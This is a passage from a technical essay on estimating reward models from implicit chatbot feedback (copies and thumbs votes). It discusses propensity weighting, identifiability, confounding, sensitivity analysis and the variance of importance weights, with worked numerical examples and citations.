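| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

All three final pairs multiply to 0.10, but the estimated approval rate ranges from 12% to 82%, depending on a choice the developer made before looking at any data.

Wang and colleagues train neural networks by small gradient steps, so their estimates don't follow these paths exactly. A network also gives similar values to similar texts, which limits the pairs it can reach. These limits might well help in practice, but they come from the network's design and from how training starts and stops, and the log contains no evidence that they lead to the right pair.

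### Two heads that can trade places

ImplicitRM's two estimators, or "heads", have the same architecture and input. Suppose they swap outputs, so that $\hat r$ becomes $\hat e$ and vice versa. In the formulas for the four groups, "negative and active" swaps with "positive and passive", and the other two groups stay the same. The reward model's loss and the propensity model's loss also swap, so their sum doesn't change. The constant $\varepsilon$ affects both heads in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish them either.

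If training can reach the correct pair of models, it can therefore reach the reversed pair too. In the running example, the correct reward model scores chat at 0.8 and factual answers at 0.6. With the heads reversed, the "reward model" scores chat at 0.1 and factual answers at 0.5, which ranks them in the wrong order.

Could a developer avoid this by restricting the shape of the two functions? Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, study the case where both are logistic:

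$$y(x) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta^{\top}x), \qquad e(x) = \sigma(\gamma_0 + \gamma^{\top}x).$$

They prove that if two such pairs have the same product for every possible $x$, the pairs are either identical or the same pair in swapped order. This is progress because it cuts infinitely many explanations down to two. The proof works because the assumption excludes most alternatives. For example, a propensity of 1 everywhere would require the copying rate to be a logistic function, and the product of two logistic functions generally isn't one.

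To choose between the remaining two, Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that the coefficients in $\beta$, including the intercept, are larger in total absolute size than those in $\gamma$. This roughly means that approval depends more strongly on the features than the propensity does, which seems doubtful for copying. If one feature marks a response as factual, its coefficient in the running example is about 1.0 in size for approval and 2.2 for the propensity. With the intercepts included, the totals are 2.4 and 4.4, so the rule would choose the reversed pair.

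Liu and colleagues use a different model, which describes how unlabeled responses, both liked and disliked, differ from labeled ones. It too is identified only up to switching the liked and disliked groups. They suggest resolving this by assuming, for example, that fewer than half of the unlabeled cases are positive. That assumption is reasonable for a disease that doctors rarely miss, but it would fail in the running example, where users like about 63% of the responses they don't copy.

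Even a proof of consistency may not solve the problem. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, prove that a method based on two logistic functions predicts the observed labels nearly as well as possible when there is enough data. In a log of copies, that would guarantee good predictions of who copies but not, by itself, a correct approval rate. Rejchel and colleagues use the same kind of assumption about coefficient size to decide which function is which. ImplicitRM's heads are more flexible than logistic functions, so even the two-way result isn't guaranteed for it.

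### What would identify the approval rate

The simplest assumption is that the propensity is a constant $c$, so every liked response has the same chance of being copied. Researchers call this "labeling completely at random." The copying rate is then $c$ times the approval rate, so ranking responses by copying rate gives the correct order. Calculating the approval rates themselves still requires the value of $c$. If A and B are copied 40% and 10% of the time, their approval rates are 80% and 20% if $c$ is 0.5, but 100% and 25% if $c$ is 0.4.

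ImplicitRM's main simulation satisfies this assumption. Wang and colleagues made the chance of acting depend on nothing about the response except whether the simulated user liked it. Simulated users were therefore no more likely to copy a factual answer they liked than a chat response they liked, although that difference is the method's motivating example.

A developer can't use the log alone to test whether the propensity is constant, because any value of $c$ at least as large as the highest copying rate will fit, with $y(X) = s(X)/c$. A test needs outside information, such as the overall share of responses that users like. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of A and B, users copy 25% of responses overall, and a survey finds that they like 70%. A constant propensity would have to be 0.25/0.7, or about 0.36, and users would then have to like A 112% of the time, which is impossible. The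 survey result rules out a constant propensity but isn't enough to rank A and B, since approval rates of 40% for A and 100% for B average 70%, and so do 100% for A and 40% for B.

Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, developed a general test that uses the overall share of positives:

1. Train a classifier to predict which examples have labels.
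2. Take the labeled examples and add the highest-scoring unlabeled ones until the set has the expected number of positives.
3. Repeatedly assign fake labels at random within this set.
4. Check whether the examples with real labels differ from the whole set more than the examples with fake labels do.

In experiments, the best versions of the test kept false alarms at or below the intended 5%. But the share of positives usually had to be assumed, and when the assumed share was too high, the test often rejected a correct constant propensity. An overestimate fills the set with negatives, which makes the labeled examples look unusual.

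A weaker assumption is enough for ranking. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) describes the case where the propensity rises with the probability of being positive. Copying rates would then rank responses correctly. It gives the plausible example that people are more likely to click on ads that interest them more. The assumption fails in the running example because users like chat more but copy it less.

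Another way to identify the propensity is to find responses that everyone likes, because the copying rate on those responses is the propensity. If the propensity is constant, one group of such responses is enough. Bekker and Davis (2018) extend the idea to propensities that depend on a few known features, as long as every combination of those features includes some examples that are certainly positive. In their example of finding commercial web pages, any page with a "buy" button is certainly commercial.

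For a chatbot, this would mean finding some chat replies and some factual answers that every user likes. It isn't obvious how a developer would find these, especially the chat replies. The idea also fails if the propensity depends on every detail of the text. Each combination of details would then contain only one kind of response, so the assumption would require every user to like every response.

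Bekker and Davis fit the two models by expectation–maximisation, using the same formula as ImplicitRM for the chance that a user liked an unlabeled item. They point out that the data would be explained perfectly if the propensity were 1 everywhere and every uncopied response counted as disliked. To avoid this solution, they lower the estimated propensities at every step. Preferring lower propensities may be sensible, but the preference comes from the researchers rather than the data.

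The most dependable approach is to control the propensity. A hospital with a fixed testing protocol knows each patient's probability of being tested, so it can divide by that probability. A chatbot developer could choose responses at random and ask the users who received them whether they approved. If 400 users answer about chat replies and the true approval rate is 80%, the estimate will usually be within four percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell whether users approve of 80% of chat replies and copy a tenth of those, or approve of 10% and copy most of those. But 400 answers are too few to learn the approval rate of each response, and if many users ignore the question, their opinions are missing again.

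### Why search engines can swap documents

Search engines face a similar problem, since clicks depend on position as well as relevance. A common solution is a two-tower model, in which one network scores the document $d$ for the query $q$, another scores the position $k$, and the model adds the two scores:

$$P(\text{click}) = \sigma(\gamma_{q,d} + \theta_k).$$

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when clicks identify the two scores. Suppose one document always appears first and gets clicks 50% of the time, for a total score of 0, and another always appears second and gets clicks 27% of the time, for a total score of −1. The second document may be one point less relevant, or the documents may be equally relevant and the second position may lower the score by one point. The second document could even be one point more relevant, if the second position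 lowers the score by two.

Showing the first document in second place would settle this. If its click rate falls to 27%, moving down one place lowers the rate by one point and the documents are equally relevant. Not every document has to appear in every position. Two positions are linked if the same document appears in both for the same query. If the links connect all the positions, directly or through others, the clicks identify all the scores up to one shared constant. *Identifiability Matters* (2023) had proved a similar result for models that multiply relevance and position effects. It also found that large real datasets can fail the condition, and proposed either swapping documents or treating some positions as equivalent.

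Hager and colleagues prove that swaps are unnecessary if similar documents appear in different positions and the relevance score changes gradually as document features change. If two documents have feature vectors $x_1$ and $x_2$, the ambiguity between their positions is at most $2L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$, where $L$ limits how fast the score can change. Identification is therefore approximate and improves as the documents get more alike. It is harder with more features, because close matches become rare, and with deep networks, whose scores can jump after a small change in the input.

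The paper's simulations fit the theory. Training used data from the Bing search engine and a million simulated search sessions. A model with a separate score for each document and query failed to recover the position effects when the order of results never changed, but succeeded once the simulation shuffled some results. Models based on document features succeeded even with a fixed order, provided the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumed.

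It's hard to do the same for chatbots. A search engine can move a document without changing its relevance, but the chance that a user copies a response depends on the text itself, and ImplicitRM gives the same text to both heads. A developer can't expect users to copy a friendly chat reply as often as a factual answer just because it appears in the same place.

Changing the interface would help only a little. Suppose a developer gives a random half of users a larger copy button, and copying of chat replies rises from 8% to 16%. If the button doesn't affect approval, it doubled the propensity. But the propensity could have gone from 10% to 20%, with 80% of users approving, or from 40% to 80%, with 20% approving. The experiment only raises the lower bound on the approval rate from 8% to 16%.

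### When the log shows who responded

A developer with a log of thumbs up and down can check a propensity model against the record of who voted. But the weights can still be wrong if satisfied and dissatisfied users vote at different rates. In the earlier example, this raised an estimated approval rate from 60% to 72%, and the error can be much larger.

Suppose 1,000 users read the same response and 800 are satisfied. Satisfied users vote 5% of the time and dissatisfied users 20% of the time, which gives 40 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. The overall propensity, $P(T=1 \mid X)$, is 8%, so inverse propensity weighting multiplies every vote by 12.5. The weighted total is 500 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down, and the estimated approval rate is still 50% because every vote got the same weight.

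The right weights would be 20 for a thumbs up and 5 for a thumbs down. But the log would be the same if 500 users were satisfied and everyone voted 8% of the time. Without assumptions about the 920 users who didn't vote, the approval rate could be anything from 4% to 96%.

The independence assumption for clicks is that, given the recorded features, whether a user sees an item is unrelated to whether it is relevant to them. According to *Adversarial Counterfactual Learning and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2020), this is rarely true, or at least impossible to examine, unless the features include everything that affects both. *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) takes the practical view that when the data don't identify preferences as a result, recommender systems still need reasonable estimates of them, because they have to recommend something.

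The size of the distortion has a simple formula. Let $e_1$ be the voting rate of satisfied users and $e_0$ that of dissatisfied users. Then

$$\frac{\text{thumbs up}}{\text{thumbs down}} = \frac{e_1}{e_0}\cdot\frac{y}{1-y}.$$

In the example, the true odds of approval are 4 to 1 and the ratio of voting rates is 1/4, so the observed odds are 1 to 1. A developer who doesn't know the ratio can at least try different values. If votes are evenly split and neither group votes more than four times as often as the other, the approval rate is between 20% and 80%. Reporting this wide range is more honest than reporting a precise 50%.

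The error may also matter little. If $e_1/e_0$ is the same for every response, ranking responses by their share of thumbs up still gives the correct order. If the reward is also the logarithm of the odds, the error adds the same constant to every score, which cancels out when a developer trains a policy with a KL penalty. The error is more serious when the ratio varies between responses. Users might complain about a wrong date far more readily than about a dull conversation. The votes would then make factual answers look worse than chat, even if users were equally happy with both.

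Asking a random sample of silent users would reveal the problem. In the example, 760 of the 920 silent users (83%) are satisfied, compared with half of the voters. Such a gap would show that the voters were unrepresentative, however well the propensity model predicted who votes.

### When different users see different responses

Suppose every user votes honestly, so there is no missing feedback at all. A developer may still draw the wrong conclusion about which response is better, because a reward model has to predict what people would think of responses that they didn't see. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with such questions, usually requires three assumptions:

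- A user's recorded opinion of a response is the opinion they would have whenever they received it, regardless of what other users received.
- Among users who look the same in the log, which response a user receives is unrelated to what they would think of each response.
- Every kind of user, as far as the log distinguishes them, has some chance of receiving every kind of response that the developer wants to compare.

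The third assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If every accurate answer in the log is also long, the data can't show whether users like accuracy or length. A reward model that scored answers by length would fit the log just as well, but it would give high scores to long, inaccurate answers.

The second assumption fails when users have different aims that the log doesn't record. Suppose half the people who ask a math question are students who want to learn the method, and half are workers who just need the result. The assistant remembers earlier conversations, so it gives full explanations to 90% of the students and bare answers to 90% of the workers. The reward model receives only the question and the response.

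| | Students' approval | Workers' approval | Approval in the log | Approval if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 90% | 30% | 84% | 60% |
| Bare answer | 80% | 70% | 71% | 75% |

Explanations look better in the log because most of the people who received them were students. But giving everyone bare answers would do better than giving everyone explanations. This is confounding, because the user's aim affects both which response they receive and what they think of it. Weighting by the probability of voting can't correct it, since everybody voted.

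If the log recorded users' aims, the developer could compare the responses within each group. The reward model could then learn that students prefer explanations and workers prefer bare answers, which a single average score hides. If the log doesn't record aims, the developer can choose the kind of response at random for some users, regardless of what the assistant remembers about them. If those users all say what they think, their votes will show approval rates close to 60% and 75%.

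## What happens to the reward model when the propensities are wrong?

When a reward model is trained on a log of copied responses, any error in the propensities causes an error in the reward. The same error often does no harm with a log of thumbs up and down, provided that whether a user votes is independent of whether they approve, given the response. This difference matters because a developer usually can't detect the error from the data.

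### Copies: the error goes into the reward

The unbiased loss for copies divides each copy by the true propensity $e(X)$. Suppose a developer uses an estimate $\hat e(X)$ instead. Users copy the response at the rate $y(X)\,e(X)$, so the average loss is

$$m\,\ell_1 + (1-m)\,\ell_0, \qquad m = y(X)\,\frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)}.$$

This is the ordinary loss for a response that a share $m$ of users like. If $m$ is at most 1, the reward that minimises it is

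$$\hat r(X) = y(X)\,\frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)}.$$

If the estimated propensity is twice the true one, the estimated reward is half what it should be. ImplicitRM learns its propensities during training, but its estimates converge to values where $\hat r\hat e$ equals the copying rate, so its estimated reward $\hat r$ is also the copying rate divided by the estimated propensity $\hat e$.

Suppose users like 90% of replies in open dialogue and copy 10% of the ones they like, while they like 60% of factual answers and copy 50% of those. They then copy 9% of the dialogue replies and 30% of the factual answers.

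| Error | $\hat e$, dialogue | $\hat e$, factual | Reward, dialogue | Reward, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both doubled | 0.2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Only dialogue doubled | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Silence counts as dislike | 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Both halved | 0.05 | 0.25 | close to 1 | close to 1 |

Doubling both propensities makes both rewards too low but keeps dialogue ahead. Doubling only the dialogue propensity, to 0.2, puts factual answers first. Any dialogue estimate above 0.15 would do this, because users like dialogue only 1.5 times as often as factual answers. An estimate of 0.2 still brings the dialogue score much closer to the truth than treating silence as dislike does, but not close enough to get the ranking right.

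Estimates that are too low cause a different problem. Halving both propensities gives $m = 1.8$ for dialogue and 1.2 for factual answers. The coefficient of $\ell_0$ is then negative, so the loss falls without limit as the reward approaches 1. Both kinds of response end up with nearly the same score.

A cautious guess at the propensity doesn't help much either. Furmańczyk and colleagues start their algorithms with a propensity halfway between the copying rate $s$ and 1. Without further training, that guess would give a reward of $2s/(1+s)$, which is 0.17 for dialogue and 0.46 for factual answers. This reward rises with $s$, so it ranks responses exactly as the raw copying rates do.

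The errors that matter most for a policy are those that differ between responses to the same prompt. An error that depends only on the prompt multiplies all the rewards for that prompt by the same number, which preserves their order and has an effect like changing $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. But someone who asks how to get over a breakup could receive a sympathetic reply or a list of tips, and users may copy the tips far more often. Suppose the two responses have the approval rates and propensities of dialogue and factual answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the correct rewards would multiply the odds of the sympathetic reply by about 20. With the dialogue propensity doubled, training would divide those odds by about 4.5.

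Wang and colleagues tested a version of ImplicitRM with a frozen propensity model. $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the rewards explain, fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on a dataset of safety judgments and from 0.31 to 0.22 on a dataset of helpfulness ratings. They concluded that propensities differ between responses. But $R^2$ also falls when every reward is too high or too low by the same factor, and their simulation gave every liked response the same propensity. The result therefore shows that wrong propensities hurt the reward model, but it doesn't show that differences in propensity between responses caused the drop.

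### Votes: the error cancels

With thumbs up and down, inverse propensity weighting multiplies the loss on each vote by $1/\hat e(X)$. If voting and approving are independent given the response, the average is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{T}{\hat e(X)}\,\ell^* \,\Big|\, X\right] = \frac{e(X)}{\hat e(X)}\Big[\,y(X)\,\ell_1 + \big(1-y(X)\big)\,\ell_0\Big].$$

The error now multiplies the whole bracket. It can change how much this response counts in the loss, but the reward that minimises the bracket is still $y(X)$. For example, 1,000 dialogue replies might get 90 thumbs up and 10 thumbs down. The correct weight of 10 turns these into 900 and 100, and a wrong weight of 5 turns them into 450 and 50, so the approval rate is 90% with either weight.

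If the reward model is flexible enough to give every response its own best score, it can minimise all the brackets at once. With unlimited data, any positive weights then lead to the same reward model, so correct weights do no better than equal or wrong ones. Wrong weights still bias the loss, but the reward is exactly right, so an accurate reward model doesn't always need an unbiased loss.

A reward model that scores chat and factual answers separately doesn't have to average the two kinds, unlike the estimator in the first section's example. That estimator described all responses with one number, so its result depended on how many votes came from each kind, and it gave an approval rate of 63% instead of 70%.

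None of this helps if dissatisfied users vote more often than satisfied ones, because the proportions inside the bracket are then wrong.

### Reward models that can't fit everything

A reward model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the right score to every response. Fitting the model then means accepting larger errors on some responses to get smaller errors on others, and the propensity weights determine which responses get the smaller errors.

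Suppose a reward model scores responses only by whether they are short or long. Users prefer short replies in dialogue but long answers to factual questions. The log has equal numbers of all four kinds of response, and users vote on a tenth of the dialogue replies and half of the factual answers.

| | Approval, dialogue | Approval, factual | Reward with correct weights | Reward with equal weights |
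|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 98% | 55% | 76.5% | 62.2% |
| Long | 82% | 65% | 73.5% | 67.8% |

With equal weights, most of the votes come from factual answers, so the reward model scores long responses higher. Correct weights give dialogue its proper share, so the model scores short responses higher instead. This is right if the model must favor one length for everything, but it is still wrong for factual answers.

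The statistical theory goes back to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Covariate shift means that the training inputs have a different distribution from the inputs of interest, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Shimodaira showed that with a misspecified model and a large sample, the best weights are the ratio of the two distributions. For votes, Bayes' rule gives this ratio as

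$$\frac{P(X)}{P(X \mid T=1)} = \frac{P(T=1)}{e(X)},$$

which is the inverse propensity times a constant. When the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result for correct models to finite samples. They proved that, with enough data and under some regularity conditions, the unweighted estimate has an excess loss of at most roughly

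$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples. The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how much information an average example gives about the model's parameters, in the training data and the data of interest respectively. No other method can do better by more than a constant factor. Suppose the model in the running example has one score for dialogue and one for factual answers. Only a sixth of the votes are on dialogue, so the trace is $0.5/(1/6) + 0.5/(5/6) = 3.6$, compared with 2 if the votes were split evenly. Uneven voting makes each vote less useful, and weighting can't recover the missing information.

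Ge and colleagues expect large modern reward models to be close to correctly specified. There is reason to doubt this for ImplicitRM, which trains only a small network on top of a frozen language model. If the frozen model represents sincere sympathy and stock phrases almost identically, the small network can't score them very differently. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and Kanagawa (2023) found in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that even nonparametric models, whose complexity can grow with the data, need weights to get the best approximation when they are misspecified.

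### The system that chose the responses

The same mechanism is well studied in search engines. Researchers had noticed that as a search engine got better at putting relevant results first, two-tower models trained on its clicks got worse at ranking. One explanation was confounding, since better documents also tended to get better positions. Hager and colleagues argue that the main causes are misspecified models and a flaw in how researchers simulated the search engines.

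Their argument resembles the one for votes. Let $\pi(d,k \mid q)$ be the probability that the search engine shows document $d$ in position $k$ for query $q$, and let $\epsilon(q,d,k)$ be the true click probability minus the model's prediction. Training stops when, for every document,

$$\sum_k \pi(d,k \mid q)\,\epsilon(q,d,k) = 0,$$

and when a similar sum over documents is zero for every position. If the model can predict every click probability correctly, all the errors are zero and $\pi$ makes no difference. The search engine then adds no bias, as long as its data identify the model. If the model can't predict them all, only weighted averages of the errors are zero. When the errors are related to where the search engine places documents, the model shifts its scores to make those averages cancel.

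Hager and colleagues simulated three such failures. They fitted a linear model to nonlinear behaviour, hid 36 of the 136 document features from the model, and sorted the results by expert labels that the features couldn't fully predict. The estimated position effects were slightly wrong even with completely random rankings, and became more wrong as the rankings became less random. Putting the worst documents first was just as harmful as putting the best first, so ranking quality didn't cause the error.

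Weighting each example by $1/\pi(d,k \mid q)$ removed the extra error whenever the rankings had some randomness, but not the error from misspecification. It had no effect when each document always appeared in the same position. These were idealised simulations, and in practice a developer would have to estimate $\pi$ too. The chatbot that remembered who was a student and who was a worker could cause a similar problem, because the reward model didn't receive those memories.

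### Do weights affect deep networks at all?

Neural networks can often fit every training example. Weights set the trade-off between one error and another, so they may have no effect on a network that makes no errors. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training that later faded. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs had no clear relation to its weights. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image's label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting values.

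They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. With extreme weights, the effect of weighting took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four. Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) preserved some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples from one class still worked when weighting did not.

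A later paper, *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021), explains most of this by studying linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. If a line can separate the two classes perfectly, training approaches the line with the widest margin, whatever the importance weights are. But the paper's bound on the remaining distance shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps could take until step one million. If no line can separate the classes, the weights affect the final classifier.

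Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, put the blame on the cross-entropy loss rather than on the size of the network. For an example that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin $z$, this loss is about $e^{-z}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}.$$

With cross-entropy, even a weight of 256 is equivalent to subtracting only 5.5 from the margin, which matters less as margins grow. With a loss of $1/z$, the same weight is equivalent to dividing the margin by 256, which matters however large the margin is. In experiments, weighted losses of this kind reached up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy.

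Their theory also undermines the case for unbiased weights. If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, the unbiased weight is 10, but their guarantee for the $1/z$ loss requires a weight of about 1,000.

Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, reached a similar conclusion about retraining only the last layer of a network. They considered data that this layer can't separate perfectly, and looked for the weight that minimises the higher of the two classes' error rates. If 20% of examples belong to the rarer class, the usual weight, which is the ratio of the class sizes, is 4. With five examples per parameter, the best weight in their model is 7. With 2.5 or fewer, no finite weight makes the two error rates equal.

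Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, showed how loss weights affect early training. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same result with or without weights.

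These studies weight examples by class, not by propensity, so their results don't transfer exactly. Weights probably still matter for a typical reward model, because people disagree about the same response and a small network on a frozen language model often can't fit every vote. Developers also tend to stop training early, as Wang and colleagues did with ImplicitRM after 30 passes without improvement. The effect of a given set of weights then depends on the network, the loss and the stopping time, none of which appear in a proof that the weighted loss is unbiased.

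### Wrong flip rates

The noise correction for mistaken votes needs the flip rates, $\mu$ for satisfied users and $\nu$ for dissatisfied ones. With estimates $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\nu$ in their place, the reward that minimises the average loss is

$$\hat r(X) = \frac{(1-\mu-\nu)\,y(X) + \nu - \hat\nu}{1-\hat\mu-\hat\nu},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If the rates are the same for every response, the reward rises with approval and the ranking survives. In the earlier example, where the true rates are 0.2 and 0.1 but a developer uses 0.1 for both, approval rates of 90% and 60% become rewards of 0.79 and 0.53.

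Overestimating the rates does more damage. With $\hat\mu = 0.4$ in the same example, the formula gives a value above 1 for every response that more than 71% of users like. Training pushes all of those rewards towards 1, so the reward model no longer separates good responses from excellent ones.

Rates that differ between responses can also reverse the ranking. Suppose both true rates are 0.1 for factual answers, and the developer uses 0.1 for everything. Satisfied users would have to downvote more than 37% of dialogue replies before factual answers ranked higher. This is a much larger error than the one that reversed the ranking in the log of copies, but a smaller error can reverse it when approval rates are close together.

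When a developer combines the noise correction with propensity weights, a wrong propensity still multiplies the whole loss for a response, so a flexible reward model can learn the same reward despite it. Wrong flip rates, however, still distort the learned reward. For a log of votes, measuring voting mistakes may therefore be more useful than perfecting the propensities.

### How wrong would the propensities have to be?

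A developer who can't check the propensities can still work out how large an error it would take to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. One common version assumes that the odds of acting, $e/(1-e)$, differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor $\Gamma$:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(X)/(1-e(X))}{\hat e(X)/(1-\hat e(X))} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

For a response that users copy at rate $s$, the approval rate is $s/e$. The assumption therefore limits it to

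$$s\left(1+\frac{1-\hat e}{\Gamma\,\hat e}\right) \;\le\; y \;\le\; \min\left\{1,\; s\left(1+\Gamma\,\frac{1-\hat e}{\hat e}\right)\right\}.$$

Take the estimates that gave the wrong ranking, 0.2 for dialogue and 0.5 for factual answers.

| $\Gamma$ | Approval of dialogue | Approval of factual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 38–54% | 54–68% |
| 1.5 | 33–63% | 50–75% |
| 2.25 | 25–90% | 43–98% |
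| 3 | 21–100% | 40–100% |

At $\Gamma = 1.25$ the two ranges meet, so if the error is larger, dialogue could be the better response. A developer who saw this would know not to rely on the ranking. The true propensity for dialogue is 0.1, so the true odds are 1 to 9, which differ from the estimated odds of 1 to 4 by a factor of 2.25. Dialogue's range doesn't include its true approval rate of 90% until $\Gamma$ reaches 2.25.

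The weak point is the choice of $\Gamma$. For a log of copies, it has to come from outside the log, for example from a survey. A log of votes offers some guidance, although there $\Gamma$ instead limits how far the odds of voting among satisfied or dissatisfied users can be from the overall odds for the same response. A developer can leave a known feature out of the propensity model and see how much the estimated odds of voting change. If users vote on a tenth of dialogue replies and half of factual answers, a model that doesn't distinguish them estimates 0.3 for both. The odds are then wrong by a factor of 2.3 for factual answers and 3.9 for dialogue. If some unrecorded trait of users could affect voting as much as the kind of response does, a $\Gamma$ of about 4 would be more realistic than 1.25.

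## How much variance does unbiasedness cost?

A developer who knows every propensity exactly can still get a useless estimate, because when few users vote, the estimate depends heavily on which ones happen to vote.

### The variance of a weighted vote

Suppose users approve of half of an assistant's responses and vote on 2% of them, and whether they vote doesn't depend on whether they approve. A log of 1,000 responses then contains about 20 votes, 10 of them thumbs up. Inverse propensity weighting counts each thumbs up as 50, so one more or one fewer moves the estimated approval rate by five percentage points.

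Each response contributes $Z = T\,Y^*/e$ to the average. This equals $1/e$ with probability $y\,e$, when the user approves and votes, and 0 otherwise. So

$$\mathbb E[Z] = y, \qquad \mathbb E[Z^2] = \frac{y\,e}{e^2} = \frac{y}{e}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i Z_i\Big) = \frac1n\left(\frac{y}{e} - y^2\right).$$

With $y = 0.5$, $e = 0.02$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the variance is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. The approval rate estimated from an ordinary log could therefore fall anywhere from 20% to 80%. If all 1,000 users had voted, the standard deviation would be 0.016.

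Some of this noise comes from how many users vote rather than what they think. If 24 users happen to vote instead of 20, the estimate rises to 60% even though only half of them approve. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ fixes this. Since every vote here has the same weight, the result is the share of votes that are thumbs up. Its variance is about $y(1-y)/(ne)$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.11.

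This doesn't work for a log of copies, because the developer can't see how many users were ready to act. The developer has weights only for the copies, and dividing their total by itself always gives an approval rate of 100%. So the standard deviation stays at 0.16.

A biased estimate can easily do better than this. Suppose the developer uses another language model to guess whether users liked each of the 1,000 responses, and its guesses give an approval rate of 60% on average instead of 50%.

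| Estimate | Bias | Mean squared error, 1,000 responses | Mean squared error, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| Weighted votes, normalised | 0 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| Another model's guesses | +0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The guesses are better than the weighted votes until the log reaches about 2,500 responses, and better than the normalised votes until about 1,300. A developer can estimate the variance from the log but usually doesn't know the bias. To estimate it, they would have to check the guesses against some users' actual opinions.

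### Effective sample size

A common summary of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would give about the same precision. If the weights $w$ average 1, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\mathbb E[w^2]} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{Var}(w)}, \qquad \text{estimated by} \qquad \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the log above, $w = T/e$ and $\mathbb E[w^2] = 1/e = 50$, so the 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of 20, which equals the number of votes. Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size below the number of votes. In the first section's example, users voted on a tenth of the chat answers and half of the factual answers, so $\mathbb E[w^2] = 6$, and 10,000 responses with 3,000 votes have an effective sample size of about 1,700.

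The formula is a rough guide. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that it ignores which quantity the weights are used to estimate, and that this can cause substantial error. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue that its derivation involves so many approximations that the result is hard to call even a reasonable approximation. The example shows why some caution is necessary, since the unnormalised estimate is only as precise as one from 10 fully observed responses, not 20.

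### Carrying judgments from one policy to another

Weights can also correct for a change of policy. People judged responses from the reference policy, but the developer may want the reward model to be accurate on responses from a new policy $\pi$. The weight that corrects for this is the ratio of the two probabilities, $w(a) = \pi(a \mid q)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)$, which statisticians call an importance weight. Averaged over the judged responses it equals 1, and its mean square is

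$$\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2] = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid q)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)^2} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid q)\,w(a) = \mathbb E_{\pi}[w].$$

Jensen's inequality says that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Therefore

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[w] = \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[e^{\log w}\big] \ge e^{\mathbb E_{\pi}[\log w]} = e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} \le n\,e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

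At a divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so 100,000 judged responses are worth fewer than five. The first section described a policy that picks one of two options 90% of the time where the reference policy picks each half the time, for a divergence of 0.37 nats. A response with only 27 independent choices like that has a divergence of 9.9 nats.

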